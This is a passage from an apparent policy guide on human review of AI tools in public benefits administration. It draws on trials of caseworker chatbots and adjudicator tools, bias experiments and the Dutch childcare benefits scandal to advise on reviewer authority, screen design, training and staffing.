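These are large gains, and even poor chatbots helped on average. But once chatbot accuracy reached about 80%, caseworkers' scores began to lag behind the chatbot's and then levelled off, which the researchers call the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, though they could have scored 100% by copying it. An agency that pays extra for a chatbot with 98% accuracy instead of 90% may therefore see little improvement in its caseworkers' accuracy.

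Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers, those who saw no suggestion were right 38% of the time, those who saw a right suggestion 73%, and those who saw a wrong one 18.5%. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%. Many caseworkers evidently followed wrong suggestions on questions they would have got right on their own.

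The most likely explanation is that caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement with it did not change significantly with its quality. This means they relied too much on poor chatbots and too little on good ones.

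The chatbot saved no time either. The typical question took 37 seconds with it and 38 without. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, a question that told them to pick an answer they would not otherwise choose. Gosciak and colleagues kept these participants in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Excluding these participants gave broadly similar results.

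Agency reviewers might do better, since they know SNAP more thoroughly and cover fewer programmes. The caseworkers said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The researchers also picked the most helpful right suggestion and the most plausible wrong one for each question, which may have exaggerated the effects of both. One of the researchers works at Nava Labs, part of the company whose chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers inspired the study. That chatbot answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On 89 questions that the researchers also asked in open-ended form, as a client would, its accuracy fell from 85% to 76%.

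### How accurate must an assistant be to help?

An assistant helps overall if the gains from its right suggestions outweigh the losses from its wrong ones. The study's figures are enough to work out where the two balance, although Gosciak and colleagues do not do this calculation themselves. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, then:

staff accuracy = *p* × (accuracy after a right suggestion) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy after a wrong suggestion)

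Setting this equal to the accuracy of people working alone gives the break-even point:

*p* = (alone − after wrong) ÷ (after right − after wrong)

For easy questions, this is (75 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%.

| Questions | Alone | After a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
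| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

The AI must be very accurate to help with easy questions, because most caseworkers already know the answer. A right suggestion raises their accuracy by only about 10 points, while a wrong one lowers it by 45, so one wrong suggestion cancels out more than four right ones. On hard questions, one right suggestion makes up for nearly five wrong ones.

An accuracy figure that sounds respectable can therefore be too low for routine work. If an assistant answered 85% of easy questions correctly, staff accuracy would rise from 75% to 77%, but if it answered only 76% correctly, staff accuracy would fall to 72%. An agency might do best to offer the assistant only for questions its staff find difficult, provided it can identify those questions in advance.

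The 81% figure is shaky because it comes from only four easy questions, and another four might have given a very different result. The figure for hard questions is more reliable. The formula also assumes that people react to a wrong suggestion in the same way however often they see one. The stable agreement rates in the study support this assumption for a single sitting of 45 questions, but months of daily use might change how people react.

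Breaking even is also too low a standard for questions with serious consequences. The formula counts all mistakes equally, but telling an eligible family not to apply is usually worse than encouraging an application that fails.

### Colorado's unemployment insurance trial

The other 2026 trial took place inside an agency. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department on a tool for adjudicators, the employees who decide unemployment claims. Several of the researchers had earlier argued against heavy rules for low-risk AI in benefits, so they had no obvious reason to look for a disappointing result.

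When someone quits a job and claims unemployment benefits, the adjudicator often has to question the worker or the employer about what happened. The tool read the claim and suggested topics, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among them, and the tool drafted questions that the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. The tool ran on a small open model because the claims data could not leave the agency's secure system. A stronger model might do better.

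Eight adjudicators worked through real past claims, about ten a week, alternating weeks with and without the tool. Each of the 200 selected claims was meant to go to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six quality-assurance staff and senior managers then compared drafts for the same claim side by side, without knowing which ones involved AI.

The tool made no significant difference to speed or quality. Adjudicators who used it finished four seconds sooner on average, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and the raters showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without it. The tool made questionnaires slightly longer, from 3.8 questions to 4.3. Adjudicators said it helped them handle simple claims quickly, but on complicated ones, editing used up the time they had saved.

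Yet all eight adjudicators rated the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, although only half thought it saved time. An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey might have bought the tool on the strength of these answers.

A comparison with past work would have been just as misleading, because the adjudicators in the trial also beat past work without AI. The raters compared new drafts with some of the questionnaires that the agency had actually sent when it first handled these claims. They preferred the AI's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the historical questionnaires in 31%, with the rest ties, although 90 comparisons are too few to be conclusive. When the adjudicators worked without AI, the raters preferred their drafts to the historical ones by 56% to 26%.

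So something other than the tool had improved the work. Magesh and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Managers may have chosen better-than-average adjudicators for the trial. The trial also spared the adjudicators the usual backlog and put the facts of each claim on one screen. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew someone was studying them (a Hawthorne effect). If the trial had not included a group working under the same conditions without the tool, the agency would have credited the AI with this improvement.

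Some of the trial's findings about human review are encouraging. Adjudicators sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it entirely. The raters clearly preferred the edited versions to the AI's own. Magesh and colleagues conclude that adjudicators showed no sign of relying on the AI too much or too little.

That conclusion applies to drafting questions, where there is no single right answer and an adjudicator can always add another question. The researchers did not plant faulty outputs, so the trial did not measure how often adjudicators catch errors, and it cannot show whether they would catch a mistaken recommendation to deny a claim. With only eight people, it could also have missed a modest effect.

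Two of the eight said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Their drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', but the tool closed the gap. Two people are too few to prove much, but the Los Angeles results were similar, with suggestions helping most where people struggled on their own. An agency would probably gain more by giving such a tool to new staff than to its best adjudicators. Neither trial found the time savings that agencies often hope for, and Magesh and colleagues note that vendors' demonstrations were almost entirely about speed.

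### Do reviewers correct a biased AI?

Agencies also expect reviewers to stop software from treating some groups unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were asked to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The applicants were real people who had done a short arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

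A third of the professionals decided alone, and another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and also shifted their choices against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, because the professionals' own preferences still affected their choices.

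These people often went against the AI's grades. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, yet the AI's bias still affected the results. A benefits agency should therefore not treat a high override rate as evidence that its reviewers are protecting people from discrimination.

Thirteen participants later discussed their choices in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for more guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This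 was a stylized exercise in hiring and lending, so the size of the effects may not carry over to benefits, although reviewers at benefits agencies also have an employer's targets to consider.

People may also trust an AI selectively. In experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023, participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias in the usual sense. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a later sample of Dutch civil servants, tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert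 to discrimination.

In benefits work, a reviewer may question a fraud flag on someone who seems respectable but accept the same flag on someone who does not. An average detection rate would hide this difference. An agency can test for it by giving different reviewers the same file with only the name or nationality changed.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Whether employees see the software's answer before or after judging a case may also matter. Software often shows its answer first and asks the employee to confirm or change it, so the employee never has to form an independent view. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested having people judge first in two online experiments. In one, 150 people from Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed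 AI gave a correct assessment in the first two cases and a wrong one in the third. Half the participants saw its assessment before judging, and half judged first.

Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly those who saw the assessment before judging. Agudo and colleagues describe earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people had to identify which ingredient in a dish had the most carbohydrate. Those who chose an answer before seeing the advice did better when the advice was bad, although some still followed it.

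They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there disagree with it 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers prisoners at every risk level, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, officials who checked each high-risk label carefully would probably disagree more often.

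Warning people that the AI can be wrong seems to do less. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified patterns of light and dark cells. On patterns where the AI gave bad advice, people without AI were wrong 4% of the time. People with AI were wrong 35% of the time, or 32% if they had been warned. In a later phase the warning seemed to help more, with error rates of 15% for people who had been warned and 24% for those who had not.

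It is unclear how well such results apply to trained staff. Agudo and colleagues chose members of the public partly because earlier research found that they behave like professionals. Magesh and colleagues doubt that paid online participants would have revealed the patterns they saw in Colorado. Their view is more convincing for benefits, because a reviewer who knows the rule on student earnings can spot a mistake that a member of the public would miss. An agency can take ideas from experiments on the public and then test them with its own reviewers.

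### A test to run before launch

An agency could adapt Colorado's design and add the planted errors that the Los Angeles researchers used. Suppose it wants software that recommends approving or denying food aid, and it has 20 reviewers for the test.

Testing the AI and its reviewers together first requires cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that without a known correct outcome, it is hard to tell whether an AI has unduly influenced someone. The agency's past decisions can't serve as the answers because they may have been wrong. Instead, two quality-control employees should independently decide each closed case from the original documents, and the agency should score only the cases on which they agree. The other cases are still useful, because if reviewers deny more of them with the AI than without it, the AI is pushing judgement calls towards denial.

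The sample should include cases involving the people most likely to suffer from errors, such as those with irregular wages, disabilities or limited English. Caseworkers and advocates can suggest cases. Some should come in pairs that differ by one decisive fact, such as the client's age in the question about medical travel. The sample must also include cases the AI gets wrong, preferably with errors the software has actually produced, to test whether reviewers catch them.

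The agency then gives each reviewer 60 different cases in random order, half with the AI and half without. Every case goes to some reviewers with the AI and to others without it. If there are 150 cases, four reviewers decide each case with the AI and four without it. The agency should choose reviewers at random, so that it does not test only enthusiasts, and have them work with their normal screens, deadlines and interruptions. If it is considering asking reviewers to judge before they see the AI's answer, it can test that with a further group.

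The results might look like these invented figures, in which 100 of the 150 households are eligible:

| Result | Reviewers alone | AI alone | Reviewers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials, out of 400 decisions on eligible households | 30 | 60 | 44 |
| Wrong approvals, out of 200 decisions on ineligible households | 50 | 24 | 20 |
| Correct decisions, out of 600 | 520 (87%) | 516 (86%) | 536 (89%) |

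Wrong denials rose from 30 to 44 when reviewers used the AI, because the AI wrongly recommended denial 60 times and reviewers caught only 20 of those errors (33%). The overall score improved only because reviewers wrongly approved far fewer people. Part of the agency's savings would therefore come from denying benefits to eligible households, yet a vendor could truthfully say that reviewers with the AI did better than either reviewers or the AI alone.

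It should therefore set separate pass marks in advance. Reasonable ones would be no increase in wrong denials, a minimum detection rate, and no group of applicants doing worse than it does now. The results should also include time per case and the accuracy of benefit amounts. Reviewers' opinions of the tool can help improve it but should not count towards a pass.

The increase in wrong denials from 30 to 44 could also be due to chance. If the AI had no real effect, a gap this large would still appear in about one in eleven tests, even if every decision were independent. The AI's 60 wrong denials come from only 15 households, which makes the result even less certain. An agency could reasonably add more cases. It should not launch the tool on the grounds that the increase was "not significant", because that would give the software the benefit of the doubt over the people it might harm. Small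 counties could pool their reviewers and cases to get enough of both.

The test will probably contain more AI errors than normal work does. The agency can correct the overall scores for this by using the AI's usual error rate in the break-even formula. Correcting for alertness is harder, because reviewers who see an error every few minutes may watch more closely than those who see one a week. Colorado's adjudicators also did better work during the trial than their agency had done before it. For both reasons, if the AI and its reviewers pass the test, the agency should run a small live trial with a comparison group before using the tool everywhere.

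If the tool fails, the agency has several options besides abandoning it. In the invented example, it might keep the recommendations to approve but hide the recommendations to deny, so that reviewers decide those cases unaided. That would be a different system, so the agency would have to test again.

The agency should publish the full table, including unfavorable results. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten SNAP applicants who had each been rejected at least once. They found that people often formed preferences between AI and caseworkers without clear evidence, and suggest that agencies disclose performance figures. Applicants can form a much better opinion if they know that reviewers with the AI wrongly deny 11% of eligible households, compared with 7.5% without it, than if they hear only that the software is 86% accurate and that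 a person checks every case.

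## Designing the reviewer's job

In the invented test of wrong denials, reviewers caught only a third of the AI's errors. They may lack the ability, but their working conditions could also explain the result. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation, needs a supervisor's permission to reject it and has forty more cases waiting will miss errors that she would easily spot with the file in front of her.

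A reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, enough information to judge it, a sound knowledge of programme rules, freedom to disagree without penalty, and working conditions that let her stay attentive. Two guides cover these conditions in detail. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is the Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft of the guidance it completed that July. It has four headings:

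- **People:** what reviewers know and may take into account.
- **Technology and design:** what the screen shows them, and in what order.
- **Process:** the timing of the review, workload, authority and support.
- **Governance:** training, testing and who answers for the result.

Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) says that the final guidance "mandates" clear interfaces, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the authority itself, calls the guidance practical help in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The other guide, the EDPS checklist, cites no studies for its items. The Dutch draft cites some research, along with court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff. Much of the advice in both guides therefore rests on judgement.

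### Authority to change the outcome

A reviewer with real authority can approve a household that the AI would refuse, change an amount, correct a fact, or hold the case while she asks for a document. Her decision must also be the one the household receives. In August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority applied this test to the country's tax administration, which uses more than 100 tools to select cases for attention. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) reports that the administration said people were involved in over three-quarters of these tools, and that nearly 15% had no human intervention. The authority told the administration to find out whether that involvement was meaningful, which requires that a person's assessment, not the computer's, determine the consequences.

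Small practical obstacles often keep reviewers from using their authority. The Dutch draft describes a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions for changing the record. In a benefits office, the software might rerun overnight and restore a denial the reviewer had overturned, or the notice might go out before the reviewer opens the file. If the screen has only "accept" and "reject" buttons, the reviewer cannot correct one income figure and keep the rest.

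The EDPS recommends stating the power to override in the reviewer's job description and documenting how the office will settle disagreements. The agency should also check that overrides work. It can have a reviewer override ten test cases and follow each one through to the payment and the notice.

### Information, and the Dutch childcare benefits case

A reviewer needs information beyond the output itself to judge it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that software may treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address. A reviewer can recognize this only if she learns the reason from the file or a phone call. Reviewers probably lack information they need when they keep asking colleagues why a case is in their queue, or request documents that the agency already holds.

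The Dutch childcare benefits scandal included a review with this fault. From April 2013 to November 2019, the office that paid rent and childcare benefits ran a model every month that scored applications and changes from 0 to 1 for the risk of error. Employees then reviewed by hand as many of the highest-scoring cases as staffing allowed. The junior finance minister told parliament in a letter that these employees knew neither the score nor why the case had been selected (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

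Reviewers compared each application with the legal requirements and, if they found something wrong, wrote to ask the applicant for documents. If the documents did not arrive, or the office failed to record them properly, it could wrongly cut the benefit. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment.

The model used facts such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare, and it raised the score of applicants without Dutch nationality. If reviewers had known the reasons for a score, they could have asked the parent about the distance in one phone call, and some might have objected to the use of nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, which led to a fine of €2.75 million, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). Associated Press (2020) reported that the ruling was about dual nationality,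 which the authority said tax inspectors had also used. This model, however, treated people with Dutch and another nationality the same as people with only Dutch nationality.

A later letter, Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), says that a screening team had received the scores and could pass them to staff who reviewed cases by hand. Some reviewers may therefore have known that a family had a high score, but the score alone would have given them nothing to check.

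The benefits office later examined a sample of old files, and two outside professors validated the work (*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, 2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, and the office cut or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of them. The sample included 100 childcare cases in which the office had stopped the benefit. Reviewers had written to ask for documents in 92 of these cases and received no complete reply in 88, but they sent a reminder in only 6. The law required the office to send a reminder with a deadline before stopping a payment. Thirty of the 100 families objected or asked for a revision, and 21 of them succeeded.

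The fact that reviewers did not know why families had been selected does not explain all of this. The same study found no sign that they treated these families more harshly than families selected in other checks. Until the end of 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that an employee could stop and reclaim childcare benefit if some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their share of the fee. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in its report to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law.

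But reviewers did not know the reasons, so they could not challenge the model. The office also trained the model on their results, treating them as examples of correct and incorrect applications. If a reviewer stopped a benefit because a letter went unanswered, the model could learn to rate similar families as risky. The high share of cuts is therefore weak evidence of how well the model found real errors.

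There is still a good argument for hiding the risk score from reviewers. The Dutch draft cites a 2021 experiment by Green and Chen in which people were more likely to judge something a risk when they saw an algorithm's risk score. An agency can avoid this effect and still inform reviewers by showing them the fact behind the flag, such as "home and childcare are 40 km apart", without the score.

### Competence in programme rules

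The Dutch authority suggests asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. Reviewers who could not will typically correct a misread digit but leave a misapplied rule in place, because they don't know the regulation. Agencies should therefore choose reviewers who have decided cases without software. The EDPS also recommends keeping an up-to-date list of the skills each reviewing role requires.

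Reviewers also need to know roughly how the software reaches its results. If one person cannot master both the benefit rules and the technology, the authority suggests a "team in the loop", in which the person who decides cases works with a colleague who understands the tool. This takes more staff time, so it suits a complex risk score better than a document scanner.

Expertise offers limited protection against wrong suggestions from an AI, so an agency cannot safely assume that its most senior caseworkers are immune. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience.

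### Freedom to disagree

Employees who have the formal power to override a tool may be afraid to use it. Poland's public employment service introduced a tool for profiling job seekers, and according to the handbook, the system recorded every change staff made. A trainer who had helped to design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Research cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff rarely went against the tool. This evidence comes from a single employment service, but the work is much closer to benefits administration than reading mammograms is.

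The EDPS checklist recommends recording and analysing every override. An agency needs these records to find faults in the software, but in Poland the record-keeping discouraged people from overriding it. The agency can reduce this problem by logging agreements in the same detail and keeping individual override counts out of appraisals. Reviewers should still answer for careless work, as the Dutch authority says, but wrongly agreeing with the software should count against them as much as wrongly disagreeing.

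A reviewer who is afraid to disagree leaves the same record in the logs as one who agrees, so an agency will learn more by asking reviewers privately whether they have ever let through a result they thought was wrong. If several say yes, a memo encouraging them to speak up will probably not be enough. A manager could openly thank someone for an override that was reasonable on the facts in the file but turned out to be mistaken.

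Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that some respondents to the Dutch draft shared Green's concern that individual reviewers take the blame for wider choices. The EDPS recommends looking for the underlying cause after each failure. If twelve reviewers have accepted the same misread pay slip, the cause is probably the screen or the scanner, and disciplining a reviewer will not fix it.

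### Sustained attention

If one recommendation in fifty is wrong, a reviewer who handles 25 a day will see an error about every other day. Agreeing is right in all the other cases, so it easily becomes a habit. Signs of this habit include spending as long on a household with three jobs and a lodger as on a pensioner living alone, and writing the same note in every file.

The Dutch authority suggests several ways to interrupt the routine. The software can display control questions, and reviewers can regularly decide cases without it. The agency can also mix randomly chosen cases in with flagged ones, so that reviewers cannot assume every case is suspect. Reviewers should begin these random checks with documents already on file, because a household picked by chance should not have to send new pay slips. The authority also suggests varying how the screen presents results to reviewers, but warns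 that this can change their decisions. Two similar families might get different answers because of the layout, so an agency should try the other methods first.

The EDPS recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, giving them no other work while they review, requiring breaks after demanding decisions, and deliberately inserting errors to keep them alert. Rotation and breaks are plausible, but the EDPS cites no evidence for them, and neither will help a reviewer whose caseload leaves no time to open the documents.

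### Four ways to arrange a review

An agency also has to decide what the AI does before the reviewer starts and how many people look at each case.

| Design | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a finished recommendation | Lowest, because the reviewer checks a decision instead of making one | She confirms whatever the screen proposes |
| Decide first, then see the AI's answer | A full decision on every case, plus time to settle disagreements | She enters a hasty answer to reach the AI's, or drops a correct answer to match it |
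| Use AI only to gather facts | A full decision, but with less searching and typing | She never learns about a fact that the software missed |
| Two independent reviewers | About twice the staff time, plus a third person for disagreements | Both trust the same faulty output, or each relies on the other to be careful |

Neither the Dutch draft nor the EDPS checklist cites a trial that compares these designs. The Dutch authority is wary of having reviewers approve finished recommendations because by then the decision has in effect been made, although it accepts that a thorough analysis at that point can still be meaningful. Some respondents to its consultation thought that software should never give a reviewer a final decision. That is good advice for denials but probably too strict for routine approvals, since quality-control staff can check a sample of those.

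Having the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer has the best experimental support, from Agudo and colleagues' tests on members of the public. An agency should choose this method to reduce errors, since it saves no time. The software should store the reviewer's answer before it shows its own. The agency also needs a rule for disagreements, which it can write to protect applicants. If the reviewer approves and the AI would deny, her approval stands. If she denies and the AI would approve, a colleague looks at the case before the notice goes out. This rule will let through some wrong approvals that the AI could have caught, so quality-control staff should check a sample of the approvals that the AI would have denied.

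Even when AI only gathers facts and doesn't suggest an answer, its choice of facts can steer the reviewer. Respondents to the Dutch consultation warned that people focus on the information they can see and forget what is missing. For example, a summary of an applicant's income might leave out a letter explaining that her hours have just been cut. The screen should therefore link to the whole file and list what the software looked for but did not find.

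A second reviewer will often miss the same errors as the first, because they look plausible to both. If each reviewer catches 60% of wrong denials and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − (0.4 × 0.4), or 84%. If they mostly miss the same errors, the figure could be close to 60%. The agency can make their judgements more independent by showing the AI's output to only one of them and hiding each reviewer's answer from the other. It should probably reserve this arrangement for fraud accusations and other decisions with severe consequences.

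For ordinary denials, a sensible starting point is for the AI to gather the facts and the reviewer to record a decision before she sees any recommendation. The agency can test this approach against its existing process before using it more widely.

### The reviewer's screen

The screen should show the original document beside the AI's reading of it, with the relevant line highlighted. If the software reads "$1,240.00" from a pay slip, the reviewer should be able to check that figure against the slip and correct it on the same screen. She should also be able to add a fact or ask for a missing one, as the Dutch authority recommends. The EDPS adds that the screen should mask sensitive data that the review does not require. A reviewer checking income, for instance, usually does not need to see nationality.

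The reviewer should next see the factors behind the output, in terms that she can check. She can't verify "High-risk household", but she knows where to look if she reads "Wages of $3,086 exceed the limit of $2,900; includes three pay slips from two people". Each factor should link to its evidence so that she can check the explanation instead of trusting it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that showing a risk score in red can imply fraud where there is none.

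The EDPS recommends displaying confidence scores, which are meant to measure how certain a result is. If a 98% score is accurate, about 98 of every 100 results with that score are right. The agency should check this on its own cases, because a vendor's scores may not be accurate there. It should also state what the score refers to. A 98% score for reading a figure correctly doesn't measure whether the rules count that income. The chance of a mistake also grows when a decision depends on several readings. If there are five, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so about one such case in ten would contain a mistake.

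Risk scores are even easier to misread. In the Dutch childcare and rent benefits model, a score of 0.3 was unusually high, since the average was 0.05 and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. A reviewer who did not know this could think 0.3 was low. Knowing the distribution would still not justify reading 0.3 as a 30% chance of fraud, because the model was built to predict errors.

The screen should warn reviewers about the AI system's known faults when those faults could affect the document they are reading. A reviewer who opens a handwritten pay slip should see that the current version often misreads handwriting. A list of forty faults in a manual will not help her much. Someone must also remove each warning once the vendor has fixed the fault, or reviewers will learn to ignore all the warnings.

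Finally, overriding the AI should take no more effort than agreeing with it. If agreement takes one click and disagreement takes a paragraph and a supervisor's signature, staff have an incentive to agree. The agency still needs written reasons for adverse decisions, but the explanation it requires should depend on the outcome. A denial should need the same explanation whether or not the AI recommended it, and the same rule should apply to approvals.

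### Training, practice and targets

Training reviewers can be a legal duty as well as good practice. The Dutch draft cites an Austrian court ruling that an organization must train and instruct reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The authority wants reviewers to learn which inputs matter most, how changing an input affects the output, how often the tool is wrong and which groups it flags more often. They should also learn how to reject a result, and that doing so will not count against them. The authority advises against presenting the algorithm as infallible or better than people.

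Its advice on asking applicants for more information is especially relevant to benefits. Reviewers should know how such a request affects the person who receives it. In the childcare case, a letter asking for documents was often the first step towards losing the benefit, so training should cover when to phone instead of writing and what to do if nobody replies.

The EDPS recommends scenario exercises based on known failures. An agency could build a session from 20 closed cases, six of which contain real errors made by the software. Some of the other 14 should look odd but be correct, such as a household with very high rent and a genuine lease. Otherwise reviewers may learn to reject anything unusual. Reviewers should be told the right answer after each case, while they still remember their reasoning. The guides cite no trial of such exercises, so the agency should compare reviewers' results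 before and after them.

Reviewers who always start from the software's answer may gradually lose the ability to work without it. Both guides recommend that reviewers regularly decide some cases without the AI. This might mean a few cases a week, with quality-control staff checking the results. The checks can show early on if someone's knowledge of the rules is fading, and the practice keeps the office able to work if it has to switch the system off. When the software changes, the agency should update the training. Otherwise, reviewers may watch for faults that no longer exist and miss new ones.

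Managers set the targets, so they need training too, as respondents to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out. A target of forty cases a day penalizes disagreement, even if nobody intends it to, because accepting a denial takes one click while rejecting it may take a phone call, a corrected figure and a new calculation. Reviewers may also come to see denial as the safe choice if they constantly hear about SNAP's payment error rate. That rate covers only households that receive benefits, so it can rise because of a wrongful payment but not a wrongful denial.

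Agencies should judge individual reviewers mainly by rechecking a sample of their decisions, including denials, and should give them credit for time spent contacting applicants. Agencies also need to know how quickly staff work, since slow reviews leave people without food. They should not set a target for the number of overrides, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct results.

### One denial, reviewed badly and then well

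In an invented case, a mother of two applies for food aid through SNAP. She earns $1,240 every two weeks, which the agency converts to $2,666 a month. Her 16-year-old son earns $420 a month in a shop. The income limit for the household is $2,900. The software adds the two incomes together, gets $3,086 and recommends a denial. But SNAP does not count the earnings of a school pupil under 18 who lives with a parent, so the household is within the limit.

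In the first office, the reviewer sees "DENY – 97%" in red above the total. The pay slips are two tabs away. He takes 97% as the chance that the denial is right, although it measures only how clearly the software read the figures. He confirms that $3,086 is more than $2,900. To disagree, he would have to write a justification and wait for his supervisor, and he has 31 cases to finish by five o'clock. He clicks "agree". The notice says that the household's income is too high, and the mother assumes that she has misunderstood the limit.

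In the second office, the reviewer receives the case without a recommendation. She sees the pay slips beside the figures, with a note that the software cannot tell whether a wage earner is still at school. She notices the son's date of birth, phones the mother and learns that he is in eleventh grade. She excludes his $420, checks the other conditions and records an approval. The screen shows that the AI would have denied the application only after she has recorded her decision. She selects "student earnings" from a short list of reasons, which takes no longer than agreeing would have, and the approval goes out that afternoon. Quality-control staff receive her correction and start looking for other households the agency has refused because of a teenager's wages.

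## Staff time and money

The phone call that saved the mother's food aid took time that the reviewer in the first office did not have. Agencies buy AI largely to save staff time, and Axios reports that states are using it to reduce caseloads. Oversight uses some of the time saved. If an agency budgets as though it will keep all of that time and cuts jobs to match, nobody will be free to make such calls.

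### How many reviewers does an agency need?

An agency can estimate this with a simple formula:

reviewers needed = (cases reviewed × minutes per case ÷ 60) ÷ productive hours per reviewer

Productive hours are what remains for reviewing after leave, training, meetings and breaks. For a full-time employee, 120 a month is a plausible figure.

In the earlier food-aid example, the AI recommends 32,000 approvals and 8,000 adverse decisions a month. Suppose reviewers spend 20 minutes on every adverse recommendation and 8 minutes on each of a 10% sample of approvals. That takes (8,000 × 20 + 3,200 × 8) ÷ 60, or about 3,093 hours a month, which requires 26 reviewers. If they spend only 5 minutes on each adverse recommendation, the agency needs about 9 reviewers.

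These inputs are illustrative, and the minutes per case matter most. Published measurements of how long a careful review takes in a benefits agency are hard to find, so an agency should time its own reviewers during the test before launch. It should count only reviews in which the employee opened the original documents, and use the mean time rather than the most common one. If most cases take 12 minutes but some with missing pay slips take an hour, an office staffed for 12 minutes per case will keep falling behind.

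The workload also varies from month to month. If clustered renewals raise it by a quarter, the agency needs 32 reviewers that month. Medicaid agencies can expect a lasting increase from January 2027, when many adults start renewing every six months.

Cutting the review from 20 minutes to 5 saves about 17 reviewers. If each costs $90,000 a year in pay and overheads, that is $125,000 a month. If the longer reviews catch 70% of the 400 wrong adverse recommendations and the shorter ones catch 25%, the longer reviews protect 180 more households a month, at about $700 each. The average SNAP household received about $341 a month in fiscal year 2024 (Plata-Nino, 2026, *Food Insecurity, SNAP Program Integrity, and the Need for Evidence-Based Oversight*). On these figures, the longer review is worth its cost if a wrongly denied household would otherwise go without food aid for at least a little over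 two months.

The software can also save time even with careful review. If an employee takes 30 minutes to decide a case by hand, 40,000 cases take 20,000 hours, and the full review takes only 15% of that. But this comparison overstates the savings, because staff would still have to interview applicants and chase missing documents. Neither the Los Angeles trial nor the Colorado trial found significant time savings. An agency should therefore measure the savings before it cuts any jobs.

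### The other costs

Reviewers' pay is only part of the bill. The amounts below are also invented, and assume 30 minutes for a decision by hand.

| Cost | What the agency pays for | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | The pre-launch test described earlier, with 1,200 trial decisions and two people establishing the right answers | 650 staff hours, plus an outside expert |
| Training | Two days for each of 26 reviewers, and more after major updates | 416 hours at the start |
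| System monitoring | Quality-control staff deciding 300 random cases afresh each month | 150 hours a month |
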